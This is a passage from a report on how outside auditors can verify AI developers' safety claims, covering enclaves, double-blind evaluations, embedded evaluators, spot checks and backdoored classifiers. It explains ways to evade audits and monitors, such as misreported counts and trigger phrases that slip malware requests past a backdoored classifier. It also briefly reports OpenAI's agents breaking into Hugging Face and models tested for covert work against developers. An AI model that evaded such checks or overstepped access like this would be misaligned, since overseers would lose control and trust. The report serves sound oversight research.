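During the audit, the auditor and the developer each check a fresh enclave, then send it their encrypted files. The enclave runs the auditor's code and questions against the model in a sandbox, a closed-off compartment that keeps both sides' code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The enclave then produces one overall result and an attestation that binds this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The attestation goes into a public log.

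In the last stage, the developer serves the model to users from another enclave, which checks the model's hash against the log and stops if they don't match. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the user's prompt, the answer, the model and its audit result. A user who gets a dangerous answer from a model that passed its audit could take that record to a regulator. This stage ties the audit to the program that serves customers, which the proofs of Scaramuzza and colleagues could not do. It works only if the developer is willing to serve customers from enclaves.

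For the prototype, the group ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, quantised to 4 bits per weight, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors without a GPU. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; a summarisation test; and ToxicChat, which they used to measure how often the model gave toxic output. For comparison, they also ran the quantised model without an enclave and the 16-bit version on a GPU.

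| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it cost 2.2 times as much as the same cores without an enclave because the group had to rent a larger machine. Doing without a GPU raised the cost far more. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU compares ordinary processors with a GPU, both without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, which is within the range of 41 to 50 times that Solberg measured for cryptographic proofs. An enclave on ordinary processors therefore has no real cost advantage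 over the best current proofs for language models.

Quantising the model also changed the audit's results. The quantised model's toxicity rate was close to the original's, but its MMLU accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower, partly because it had less room for text. An attestation that one model is the quantised form of another therefore doesn't show that the two would score the same.

The prototype's users have to trust Amazon. To reduce this dependence, Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' enclaves. An auditor who trusted any one of the manufacturers could then believe the result. The developer would take on more risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose its model.

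### Adding a GPU

A GPU is a separate device from the main processor, so confidential data has to travel between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect the data. The operator can attach an ordinary GPU to the processor's enclave, or use a GPU with its own enclave features, such as NVIDIA's H100. An H100 keeps unencrypted data only in its own memory and can produce its own attestation. In one common arrangement, the enclave on the main processor decrypts the data, re-encrypts it for the GPU and sends it across.

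*LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, reports that these encrypted transfers are the main bottleneck when an Intel enclave works with an H100. It also describes PipeLLM, a system that predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it while the GPU is busy. According to the survey, a model with 70 billion weights needs a GPU enclave despite the slow transfers, because ordinary processors can't read the weights from memory fast enough.

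GPU enclaves have also improved quickly. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology did not support several GPUs at once. By June 2026, a European think tank had run a model with about 744 billion weights in an enclave with eight GPUs.

### The double-blind pilots

In 2024 OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops the privacy software PySyft, tested a GPU enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial showed that the parts worked together, but neither Anthropic nor the institute had to risk anything valuable, because GPT-2, an old public model, replaced a commercial one and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced a confidential test. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), loading the files and running the computation took 1 minute 11 seconds.

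Two years later, on 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a proprietary Gemini model in an enclave. They write that a model's score is doubtful if the test questions are in its training data, just as a perfect exam score means little if the student has already seen the questions. An evaluator who sends questions through the developer's normal service has to trust that nobody keeps them.

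| | 2024 trial | AVERI's run, 2026 | Singapore's run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from Google DeepMind |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | Unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons | Private prompts from the Singapore AI Safety Institute on harmful content in Singapore's context |
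| What the developer could not see | Nothing secret to hide | Prompts and responses | Prompts and responses |
| What the evaluator could not see | Nothing secret to hide | Model weights | Model weights |
| Published score | None for a real product | None | None |

AVERI is an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, whose four grades of audit were described earlier. AVERI's prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The model ran on one H100 GPU in Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that PySyft managed how each side submitted its files, approved the code and ran the test. The party that starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other privileges.

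The hardest part was the code. In the million-conversation example, both sides can read the whole program, but Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and AVERI had reason not to let unknown code handle its prompts. Any such code is a long series of elementary operations from public libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that the developer black out the confidential parts and that a checking program confirm those parts call only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. AVERI can then approve the code without reading the confidential parts.

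This check did not cover everything in the pilot. Gemini also depends on Google's own operations, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. Two other gaps remained. Outsiders can read the source of the enclave's operating system but can't rebuild an identical copy, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report.

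Google owned the model, ran the machines and took part in the checking. This arrangement still protects well against accidents, such as an engineer letting logged prompts slip into a training set. It protects much less against a developer determined to cheat, although the pilots were also meant to guard against deliberate leaks. Isaac and colleagues write that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, but AVERI could not inspect all of the code and partly had to take Google's word for the rest.

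The enclave also did not produce the score. AVERI decrypted Gemini's responses and its staff graded them. MINT Research reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with a qualitative assessment and some small-scale figures. The public learned that the method works, but not how safe Gemini is. In the running example, the classifier would run inside the enclave, so the attestation would cover the score too.

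*Double Blind Evals* puts the computing overhead below 5%, a figure it takes from NVIDIA and did not measure in the pilot. It says most of the remaining effort went into legal agreements and code review, which sounds plausible for a first attempt. Standard contracts and reusable code should reduce that effort. Demand for both will soon grow, since Illinois will require the largest AI developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028.

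### Reading activations inside an enclave

The pilots returned text, but a probe needs the model's activations. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave for auditors who need this deeper access. An auditor could record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, identify which of the model's specialised parts handle each token, and measure how strongly each piece of the input affects the output. Separate controls restrict and monitor what leaves the enclave.

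McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report Pour Demain's measurements in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. The test model was GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, copied out the activations. The enclave slowed this work by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, whose enclave service Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in the result, but the figures are not especially flattering.

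The difference comes from how the main processor controls the GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of GPU operations. To save time, the serving software normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens reads the activations with Python code that runs between the layers, and a replayed recording skips that code. The tool therefore has to turn recording off, and the processor sends every instruction individually. In an enclave, these instructions pass through the encrypted link, so each token has hundreds of small delays instead of one.

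The group's timings show the two effects separately. The times below are for a model not named on the page, and the last column gives the results for GLM-5.1.

| How the model ran | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recording off, no vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
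| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Turning off recording accounts for almost all of the increase, and copying the activations adds very little. The percentages leave out a larger slowdown. Turning recording off made the model about 3.5 times slower even outside an enclave. An auditor who reads activations this way inside an enclave waits 2.168 seconds for something that normally takes 0.445, nearly five times as long. At that rate, a ten-GPU-hour job would take 49 GPU-hours, compared with 410 to 500 for a cryptographic proof at Solberg's ratio.

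The audit of a million conversations would probably have less overhead than this. The conversations already exist, so the model can read each one's thousand tokens together instead of producing them one at a time, and the processor sends far fewer instructions. A linear probe may not need the Python code, because it is only one more multiplication and sum, which the developer could add to the recording. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest another improvement, turning recording off only for the layers that the auditor wants to read.

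*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* makes a similar proposal, with a standard interface that gives auditors these signals without revealing the weights. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested. Pour Demain's trial suggests that this remaining work is mainly engineering.

### A language model as the classifier

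An auditor can use a probe to answer one narrow question about one model. The auditor may also have questions that are hard to write as arithmetic, such as whether a company's training data contains people's private messages. Someone could answer that by reading the records, but the two sides would have to find a person they both trusted. The auditor-in-a-box design of 2026 replaces this person with an open-weight language model, whose weights anyone can download, running in an enclave.

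The two sides first write a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. A step is either ordinary code or an exact instruction to the language model. Both sides sign the plan, check the enclave's attestation and send in their encrypted data. Both sides must sign again if any step changes.

In one example, a developer monitors its business customers' conversations. A classifier that looks for help with biological weapons could just as easily look for political opinions if the developer changed its written instruction, which the customers never see. In the plan, the language model first compares the instruction with a published monitoring policy. The process stops if the instruction goes beyond the policy. Otherwise, the model applies the instruction to the conversations. Ordinary code then removes personal details and blocks results that cover too few people,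 and a final step checks the output against the policy before the developer sees it.

Attested hardware could help with customers who insist that the developer keep no records. Without records, a developer can't notice a series of harmless-looking requests that add up to something dangerous. With attested hardware, the developer would keep the conversations encrypted, and only the enclave running the signed plan could open them. Customers would still be taking some risk, because stored records can leak.

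The designers have released working code and a demonstration that runs an open model with 31 billion weights in a real enclave. The system is still a prototype. Running a language model on a million conversations also takes far more compute than running a probe, so a language model would make more sense for questions that change often, or for the few conversations that a probe has already flagged.

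Using a language model also requires a different kind of trust. Anyone who reads the short program in the running example can see that it counts scores above 0.9. Both sides can download the language model and test it as much as they like, but they can't tell from its billions of weights how it will classify a new record. The attestation proves which model ran, not whether it classified the records correctly.

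The model also can't answer some questions because it lacks the necessary information. To judge how a company divides its computers between projects, for example, it might need details about the company's systems that no one has put in the plan. The designers therefore combine the enclave with an evaluator who works inside the company for a time. The evaluator looks at the data and part of the code, decides which questions are worth asking and turns them into plans. The enclave can then run those checks every week, and the evaluator returns occasionally to make sure the enclave still receives live data from the company's real systems.

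## The case for inspectors, spot checks and jointly controlled machines

An evaluator who works inside a company for a few months can notice things that nobody wrote into a test plan. For example, they may hear from an employee over lunch that one large customer's conversations go to a different logging system, which no proof or attestation about the first system's logs could reveal.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught this incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as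 whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

Checks that rely on people can also be used now. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare ways for rival states to check each other's AI projects. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could give some assurance with little preparation, while methods that depend on AI chips or on devices attached to them can probably be circumvented until much more research is done. But they say it is unclear how well the human methods would work, because that depends on how many people are in on a deception and how loyal they are.

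Suppose each person who knows about a deception has a 5% chance of reporting it. If a hidden logging system needs twenty engineers, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Lowering the probe's constant b takes one engineer, so the chance of a report is 5%. Inspectors and whistleblowers are therefore much better at exposing large deceptions than small technical ones. Spot checks can catch many of the small ones without new cryptography or trust in a chip's security features.

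### Running the auditor's code on the developer's machines

The simplest arrangement is remote execution, in which the auditor writes the test and the developer runs it. The developer first supplies mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but invented contents. The auditor writes the test as a program, tries it on the mock data and submits it. The developer reads the program and either asks for changes or approves it. Once it is approved, the developer runs it on the real data and returns the result.

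OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial of this method with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. EleutherAI hosted a language model's private training set, and an outside evaluator wanted to know whether the set contained information about particular biological agents. The project used three fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The set had more than 200,000 documents, which came from two public collections and a private collection from the UK AI Safety Institute that was rich in material on these agents.

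The classifier was a keyword search called TF-IDF. In its standard form, it scores a document for a search word as follows:

score = (number of times the word appears in the document) × ln(N/n)

Here N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a set of 200,000, a word that appears in 20 documents gets a multiplier of about 9.2, and a word that appears in half of them gets 0.7. The search therefore favours documents that repeat a rare word.

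| Search word | Recall | Precision | Share of all documents that the search returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% | 1 in 10,000 |
| influenza | 57% | 21% | 3 in 10,000 |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 3 in 10,000 |

The search for "RSV" had a precision of about 10% (the share of returned documents that were relevant) and a recall of 60% (the share of relevant documents that were returned). OpenMined points out that this was good enough because the aim was only a yes-or-no answer. The team could calculate these figures because it knew which documents were relevant. An auditor with a real training set would not know, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure their classifier's performance before they send it in.

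EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 flagged documents before releasing anything, and the evaluator received only a summary. That protects the data owner well, but it makes it easy for a dishonest owner to remove the worst documents.

An earlier pilot used the same arrangement on a commercial service. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers study its recommendation data in 2023. The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil-society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand, organised the project. Dailymotion loaded a secure server with data on how strongly its algorithm recommended each video. The researchers tested whether the algorithm disproportionately promoted sexually suggestive videos and found that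 it did not. Because they never saw the data, both sides avoided a long legal review.

This answer suited Dailymotion, which had supplied the data and could have refused the question. There is no sign that it interfered, but nothing in the method would have prevented it. In the running example, the developer could run the auditor's program, get 3,000 and report 1,200. OpenMined acknowledges this gap and lists ways to confirm that an evaluation ran as specified on the promised data as future work. Beers and Toner likewise mention checks against developers who delete logs or swap the audited model for another, but only as possible additions. For now, only the law, the developer's concern for its reputation and its employees' consciences deter it from sending a false reply.

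### Re-running a random sample

Re-execution makes a false reply riskier. As with sampled proofs, the developer first commits to every conversation, vector and score, and the two sides then draw some conversations at random, here 3,000. Instead of asking for proofs, the auditor has a machine that it trusts run the model and the probe on them again. If the developer altered the vectors of 0.1% of the conversations, or 1,000 in all, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

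1 − (1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 95%

The chance of finding an altered record depends on the share of records altered and hardly at all on the size of the log. A sample of 3,000 would work just as well on a billion conversations if the developer had altered 0.1% of them.

The check also takes little compute. Running the 8-billion-weight model on 3,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each requires about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. A modern GPU doing 2 × 10¹⁴ a second would need about a minute. A cryptographic proof for the same three million tokens would take seven and a half hours at FlashProve's speed.

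But a developer that altered only ten conversations would have a 97% chance of escaping detection. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor would have to re-run about 259,000 conversations, more than a quarter of the log.

The developer must also be unable to predict the sample. If it learns the 3,000 numbers before it commits, it can leave those records alone and alter any of the others.

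Rounding also gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Two correct runs of the same model can differ slightly, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches. If the auditor allows a difference of 0.05 in the probe's sum, the developer can subtract 0.05 from every sum and still pass the check. This removes the flags from all conversations that were less than 0.05 above the threshold. The auditor can look for this pattern, since ordinary rounding errors should raise the sum about as often as they lower it.

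Re-execution, like a proof or an attestation, can't reveal that the developer replaced conversations before committing to them. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that a developer might design data and code to produce fake results that pass partial re-execution. They list tests for such data and code among the open research problems.

### Planting records that should raise a flag

An auditor can detect missing conversations by holding some conversations itself. Over the month, its staff use the developer's service through ordinary accounts and make 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. At the end of the month, the developer commits to its list of flags and opens the entries for those 30 conversations. This reveals no one else's data, because the auditor wrote the requests. The developer also has to show that the flags add up to the reported total, which takes a very small proof.

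If the developer suppressed 10% of true flags at random, the chance that all 30 planted ones survived would be

0.9^30 ≈ 4%

The auditor would therefore have about a 96% chance of noticing. If the developer cut 3,000 flags to 1,200, it would be suppressing 60% of them, and five planted conversations would catch it 99% of the time. The developer can't avoid detection by deleting whole conversations, because the auditor knows that the planted ones took place.

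This check depends on the planted conversations looking like any others. The developer may recognise them if they all come from new accounts with no history and the requests use the wording of a published test set. If it recognises 20 of the 30, it can flag those correctly, and there is a 35% chance that the other ten all survive. If it recognises all 30, it is certain to pass and the check is worthless.

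The calculation also assumes that the developer suppresses flags at random. A company that wanted to protect one big customer would suppress only that customer's flags, so conversations planted through personal accounts would not reveal the suppression, however well the auditor disguised them.

The probe's own mistakes can look like suppressed flags. If it normally catches only 90% of such requests, an honest developer will fail to report about three of the 30, as would a developer who suppresses 10% of the flags from a perfect probe. So the auditor needs to know beforehand which requests the probe catches, and must find out by trying them on the model and the probe without alerting the developer.

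The auditor's staff also risk being mistaken for criminals if they keep asking for malware. Beers and Toner call for a legal safe harbour to protect AI auditors from account suspensions and legal reprisals.

### A machine that both sides guard

The re-run needs a machine that the auditor trusts and that can read the developer's conversations and weights. The developer won't send those to the auditor's office, and the auditor has little reason to trust a computer that the developer supplies. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small computing facility that both sides secure.

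The auditor supplies, guards and operates the chips to make sure the answer is right. The developer controls the space around the cluster and everything that leaves it, to protect its secrets. It can block cables and radio signals, if necessary with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops electromagnetic waves. Its guards watch the auditor's operators, check what appears on their screens and search them for storage devices on the way out.

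For the million conversations, it could work like this:

1. The auditor buys a server, and the developer examines it for transmitters and other additions.
2. They put it in a shielded room with no network connection. The auditor's guards stay with the machine, and the developer's guards control the exit.
3. The developer brings in the model and the conversations, and the auditor brings in the probe. Each side checks the other's files against the published commitments.
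4. The server runs the model and the probe on every conversation and displays one number.
5. The developer's guards let that number out, and both sides watch the drives being wiped or destroyed.

The server outputs only the count, which is a few bits, however much data goes in. The auditor doesn't have to trust a chip to withstand tampering by its owner, because the developer is never alone with the machine. The developer doesn't have to trust the chip either, because even a rigged one can't transmit data through the walls. The auditor's staff could still leave with whatever they remember, so the server should display only the count.

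The test takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ multiplications, which one modern GPU could finish in under six hours. The cluster could therefore be a single server, and the auditor would not need to sample. Sampling becomes useful when the log covers billions of conversations, or when the developer will allow only a few records on someone else's machine.

For much larger projects, with thousands of chips running for months, Baker and colleagues suggest combining the trusted cluster with other devices, such as network taps that record traffic between chips. They list building trusted clusters as future work. Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar "mutually verified data center" in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states cannot verify rules on computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. A locked room and a contract provide most of what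 a company and an auditor need to count flags, which is a much easier job than verification between two rival states.

### What warhead inspectors do

Arms-control researchers faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector can measure the radiation from a sealed container to check whether it holds a warhead, but a detailed measurement could reveal how the warhead works. Their solution is an information barrier, a closed box containing a radiation detector and a simple computer. The box checks the measurement against criteria that both countries have agreed on, such as whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and lights a green or red lamp, which is all the inspector sees. Britain and Norway started a joint project in 2007 that built and tested such a device.

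Both countries have to trust the box. The host worries that it might store the measurement, while the inspector worries that it might always show green. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector pick one at random to use and another to take apart. A host that rigged only some of them would risk discovery. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest routinely scanning all monitoring devices in data centres and completely taking apart a random sample.

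The precedent has two limits. First, an information barrier can use electronics simple enough for an expert to examine, whereas a GPU has billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that scanning the chips that analyse the data would be harder than scanning simple sensors, which is one reason to guard the whole room. Second, the barrier's green lamp shows only that an object meets the agreed criteria, so a lump of weapons-grade plutonium might pass as a warhead. Similarly, a developer that replaced conversations before bringing them into the room would go undetected.

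Baker and colleagues also draw on a simpler practice from arms control. For decades, the host country's staff have accompanied nuclear inspectors everywhere. Inspectors can learn a great deal this way, but the host's employees may speak less freely. AI companies are now working out how closely to accompany their own inspectors.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware,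 office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later and examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. METR writes that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers can't examine it, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. That judgement is worth more than Anthropic's own, since METR has no model to sell, but Anthropic chose METR. Experts in the Reuters report worry that both companies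 pick their own reviewers.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators. Apollo Research gives its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) collects details of the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Access | Limits on publication |
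|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | Not given |
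| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally; possible redactions |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training | Researchers work inside OpenAI | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This removes much of an inspector's value, because OpenAI could decline to confirm the kind of thing an inspector hears informally, such as a remark over lunch about a second logging system.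 Apollo is still allowed to tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. In the same story, carried by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that Nightingale researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

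None of these evaluators could settle the question in the running example. Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR, along with the model's architecture and legally privileged documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what its evaluators may receive, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems but does not mention users' conversations. An embedded evaluator could find out which logging systems exist and whether the developer has left one out. But counting the dangerous conversations in those systems would still require running a classifier on data that the evaluator can't read.

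All this access is voluntary. The audits that Illinois will require under SB 315 start only in 2028, and until then a developer can largely decide what an outsider sees. Lawsuits are an exception, because they can force a company to produce records that it would never show a visiting evaluator. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents of loss of control.

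## Can a tampered classifier be detected?

A zero-knowledge proof, an attestation and a jointly guarded server can each assure the auditor that the agreed probe ran on the committed conversations. None of them shows that the probe itself is free of tampering. If its supplier built it to miss certain conversations, its count would still pass every check described so far.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's tests, but the company has built in a secret weakness. It sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier always approves the loan. A dishonest supplier of a safety classifier could tell paying customers which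 odd phrase to add to a request for malware to get it past the classifier. A developer could also arrange for its own probe to miss harmful requests from one large customer.

### Querying the classifier and reading its weights

In the 2022 paper, a backdoored classifier comes with a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. To everyone else, the classifier looks like an honestly trained one.

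Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable depends on the auditor's access. If the auditor can only send queries (black-box access), the backdoor is undetectable when no efficient program can find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the honest one differ. If the auditor can also read the weights (white-box access), it is undetectable when no efficient program can tell whether the weights came from honest training or from tampering.

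A program is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, which rules out running times that double with every extra digit. The program can use any method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Earlier researchers usually called a backdoor undetectable if it got past the detectors that existed at the time, even though a better detector could later find it.

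### Why test questions can't find it

If one-way functions exist, a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier, and an auditor who can only query the classifier can't detect it. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, like the hash functions behind the developer's commitments. An auditor who relies on those commitments is therefore already assuming that one-way functions exist.

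The backdoor is hard to find by testing because it relies on digital signatures, like those on attestation reports, which only the holder of a private key can produce. The inputs that trigger the backdoor are like signed messages. The key holder can make as many as they want, but a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one.

Random sampling can catch altered records if they make up a noticeable share of the log, but it is very unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger, because almost no ordinary inputs contain one. If one string in 2^128 is a valid signature, an auditor who tries a trillion strings has about one chance in 3 × 10^26 of finding one. The backdoored classifier also scores the same as the honest one on any test set that the key holder did not write.

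The log may contain triggers if customers have used the secret phrase. A trusted person who read enough unflagged conversations might find a request for malware that the probe missed. But every probe misses some, so the miss would look like an ordinary mistake. Even an auditor who recognized the request as a trigger could not use it to make a second one, because seeing signed messages does not help anyone sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

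This kind of backdoor is not designed to be hidden from someone who reads the weights. Such a reader might notice machinery for checking signatures, which a safety classifier does not need, but still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

### Why reading the weights may not be enough

The same paper has a stronger result for a narrower class of classifiers, networks with one hidden layer that use random features. Such a network multiplies the input by a large table of random numbers and passes each result through a fixed curve, such as a cosine. Training adjusts only the last step, which takes a weighted sum of the results.

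The supplier tampers only with the random numbers. It draws them from a source that looks like ordinary randomness but contains a hidden pattern, which serves as the key. An auditor who could tell the two kinds of numbers apart could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and newer encryption standards depend on their being hard. A second version covers neural networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It relies on the assumption that no efficient program can solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of people who all know each other hidden in a huge random social network.

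An auditor could have the weights, the training data and a correct proof that the supplier followed the training method exactly, and still not know whether the classifier had been tampered with, because the proof wouldn't show where the random numbers used in training came from.

This backdoor has two weaknesses. The key holder activates it by adding the key to an input, so anyone who sees both the original and the altered input can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. And *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for the cosine version, people without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs even stronger than those the key provides. The proof that nobody can detect the tampering still holds, but the key gives its holder less of an advantage than it seemed to.

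### Hiding from unlimited computing power

The 2022 backdoors would be visible to an auditor with unlimited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that some backdoors would not be. Their result applies to deep networks of the plain feedforward type, in which each layer feeds the next, under these conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers that training never changes, and it shrinks n input numbers to a much smaller number, m.
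- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so inputs that differ clearly after the first layer still differ clearly at the end.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

Because the first layer shrinks its input so much, it must map many pairs of quite different inputs to almost the same output. Every honest network of this kind has such pairs, but finding one is as hard as the lattice problems above. The tampered network differs mainly in that its supplier knows a secret change that produces such a pair from any input. Inspecting the weights would reveal very little, because honest weights also allow such changes, even though nobody knows them.

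The tampering does leave a faint trace. The standard measure of it is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap that any test could achieve between its alarm rate on tampered networks and its alarm rate on honest ones. Here the distance is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. If the first layer shrinks a million numbers to 100, that comes to

√(100 / 1,000,000) = 0.01

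A test that raised a false alarm on 5% of honest networks would then catch at most 6% of tampered ones.

Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple test that comes close to this limit. The auditor adds up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. For an honest network of this size, the total should be about 100 million, give or take 14,000. Tampering lowers it by about 100, so the auditor would need tens of thousands of separately trained networks from the same supplier to detect the difference.

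The formula is much weaker for small networks. The group's demonstration network, which compares pictures of clothes, shrinks 784 numbers to 256, so the formula gives a distance of √(256/784), or 0.57, which would allow quite a good detector. In the group's tests of single layers, the secret brought the outputs of two inputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than three search methods could. But those layers shrank 100 numbers to between 10 and 30, so the formula does not show that the tampering was well hidden. The group left exact estimates for particular sizes to later work. They think it is plausible that no efficient test would find the tampering, even where one with unlimited computing power could.

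The key also gives its holder less power than the 2022 backdoors do. The holder can turn one input into a very different one with nearly the same output, but can't choose a malware request and make the network call it harmless. Most ordinary classifiers also break the second condition. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories has to reduce each picture to ten numbers at the end, which destroys the distances between pictures. The group therefore demonstrated the backdoor on a network that outputs a long list of numbers describing each picture.

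*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers closer to the ones people use, altering the weights of image classifiers that are already trained. An auditor who could detect the change could also solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of very many measurements. However, the honest model in the proof is the original with a little random noise added to its weights. An auditor who knows the hash of the untouched original would therefore see that the file had changed, and could ask why anyone had added noise.

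| Result | Classifiers covered | What the auditor may do | Assumed to be hard | What the key holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Send queries | Reversing a one-way function | Change the answer on any input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine features | One hidden layer, random features | Read weights and training data | Lattice problems | Change the answer on any input |
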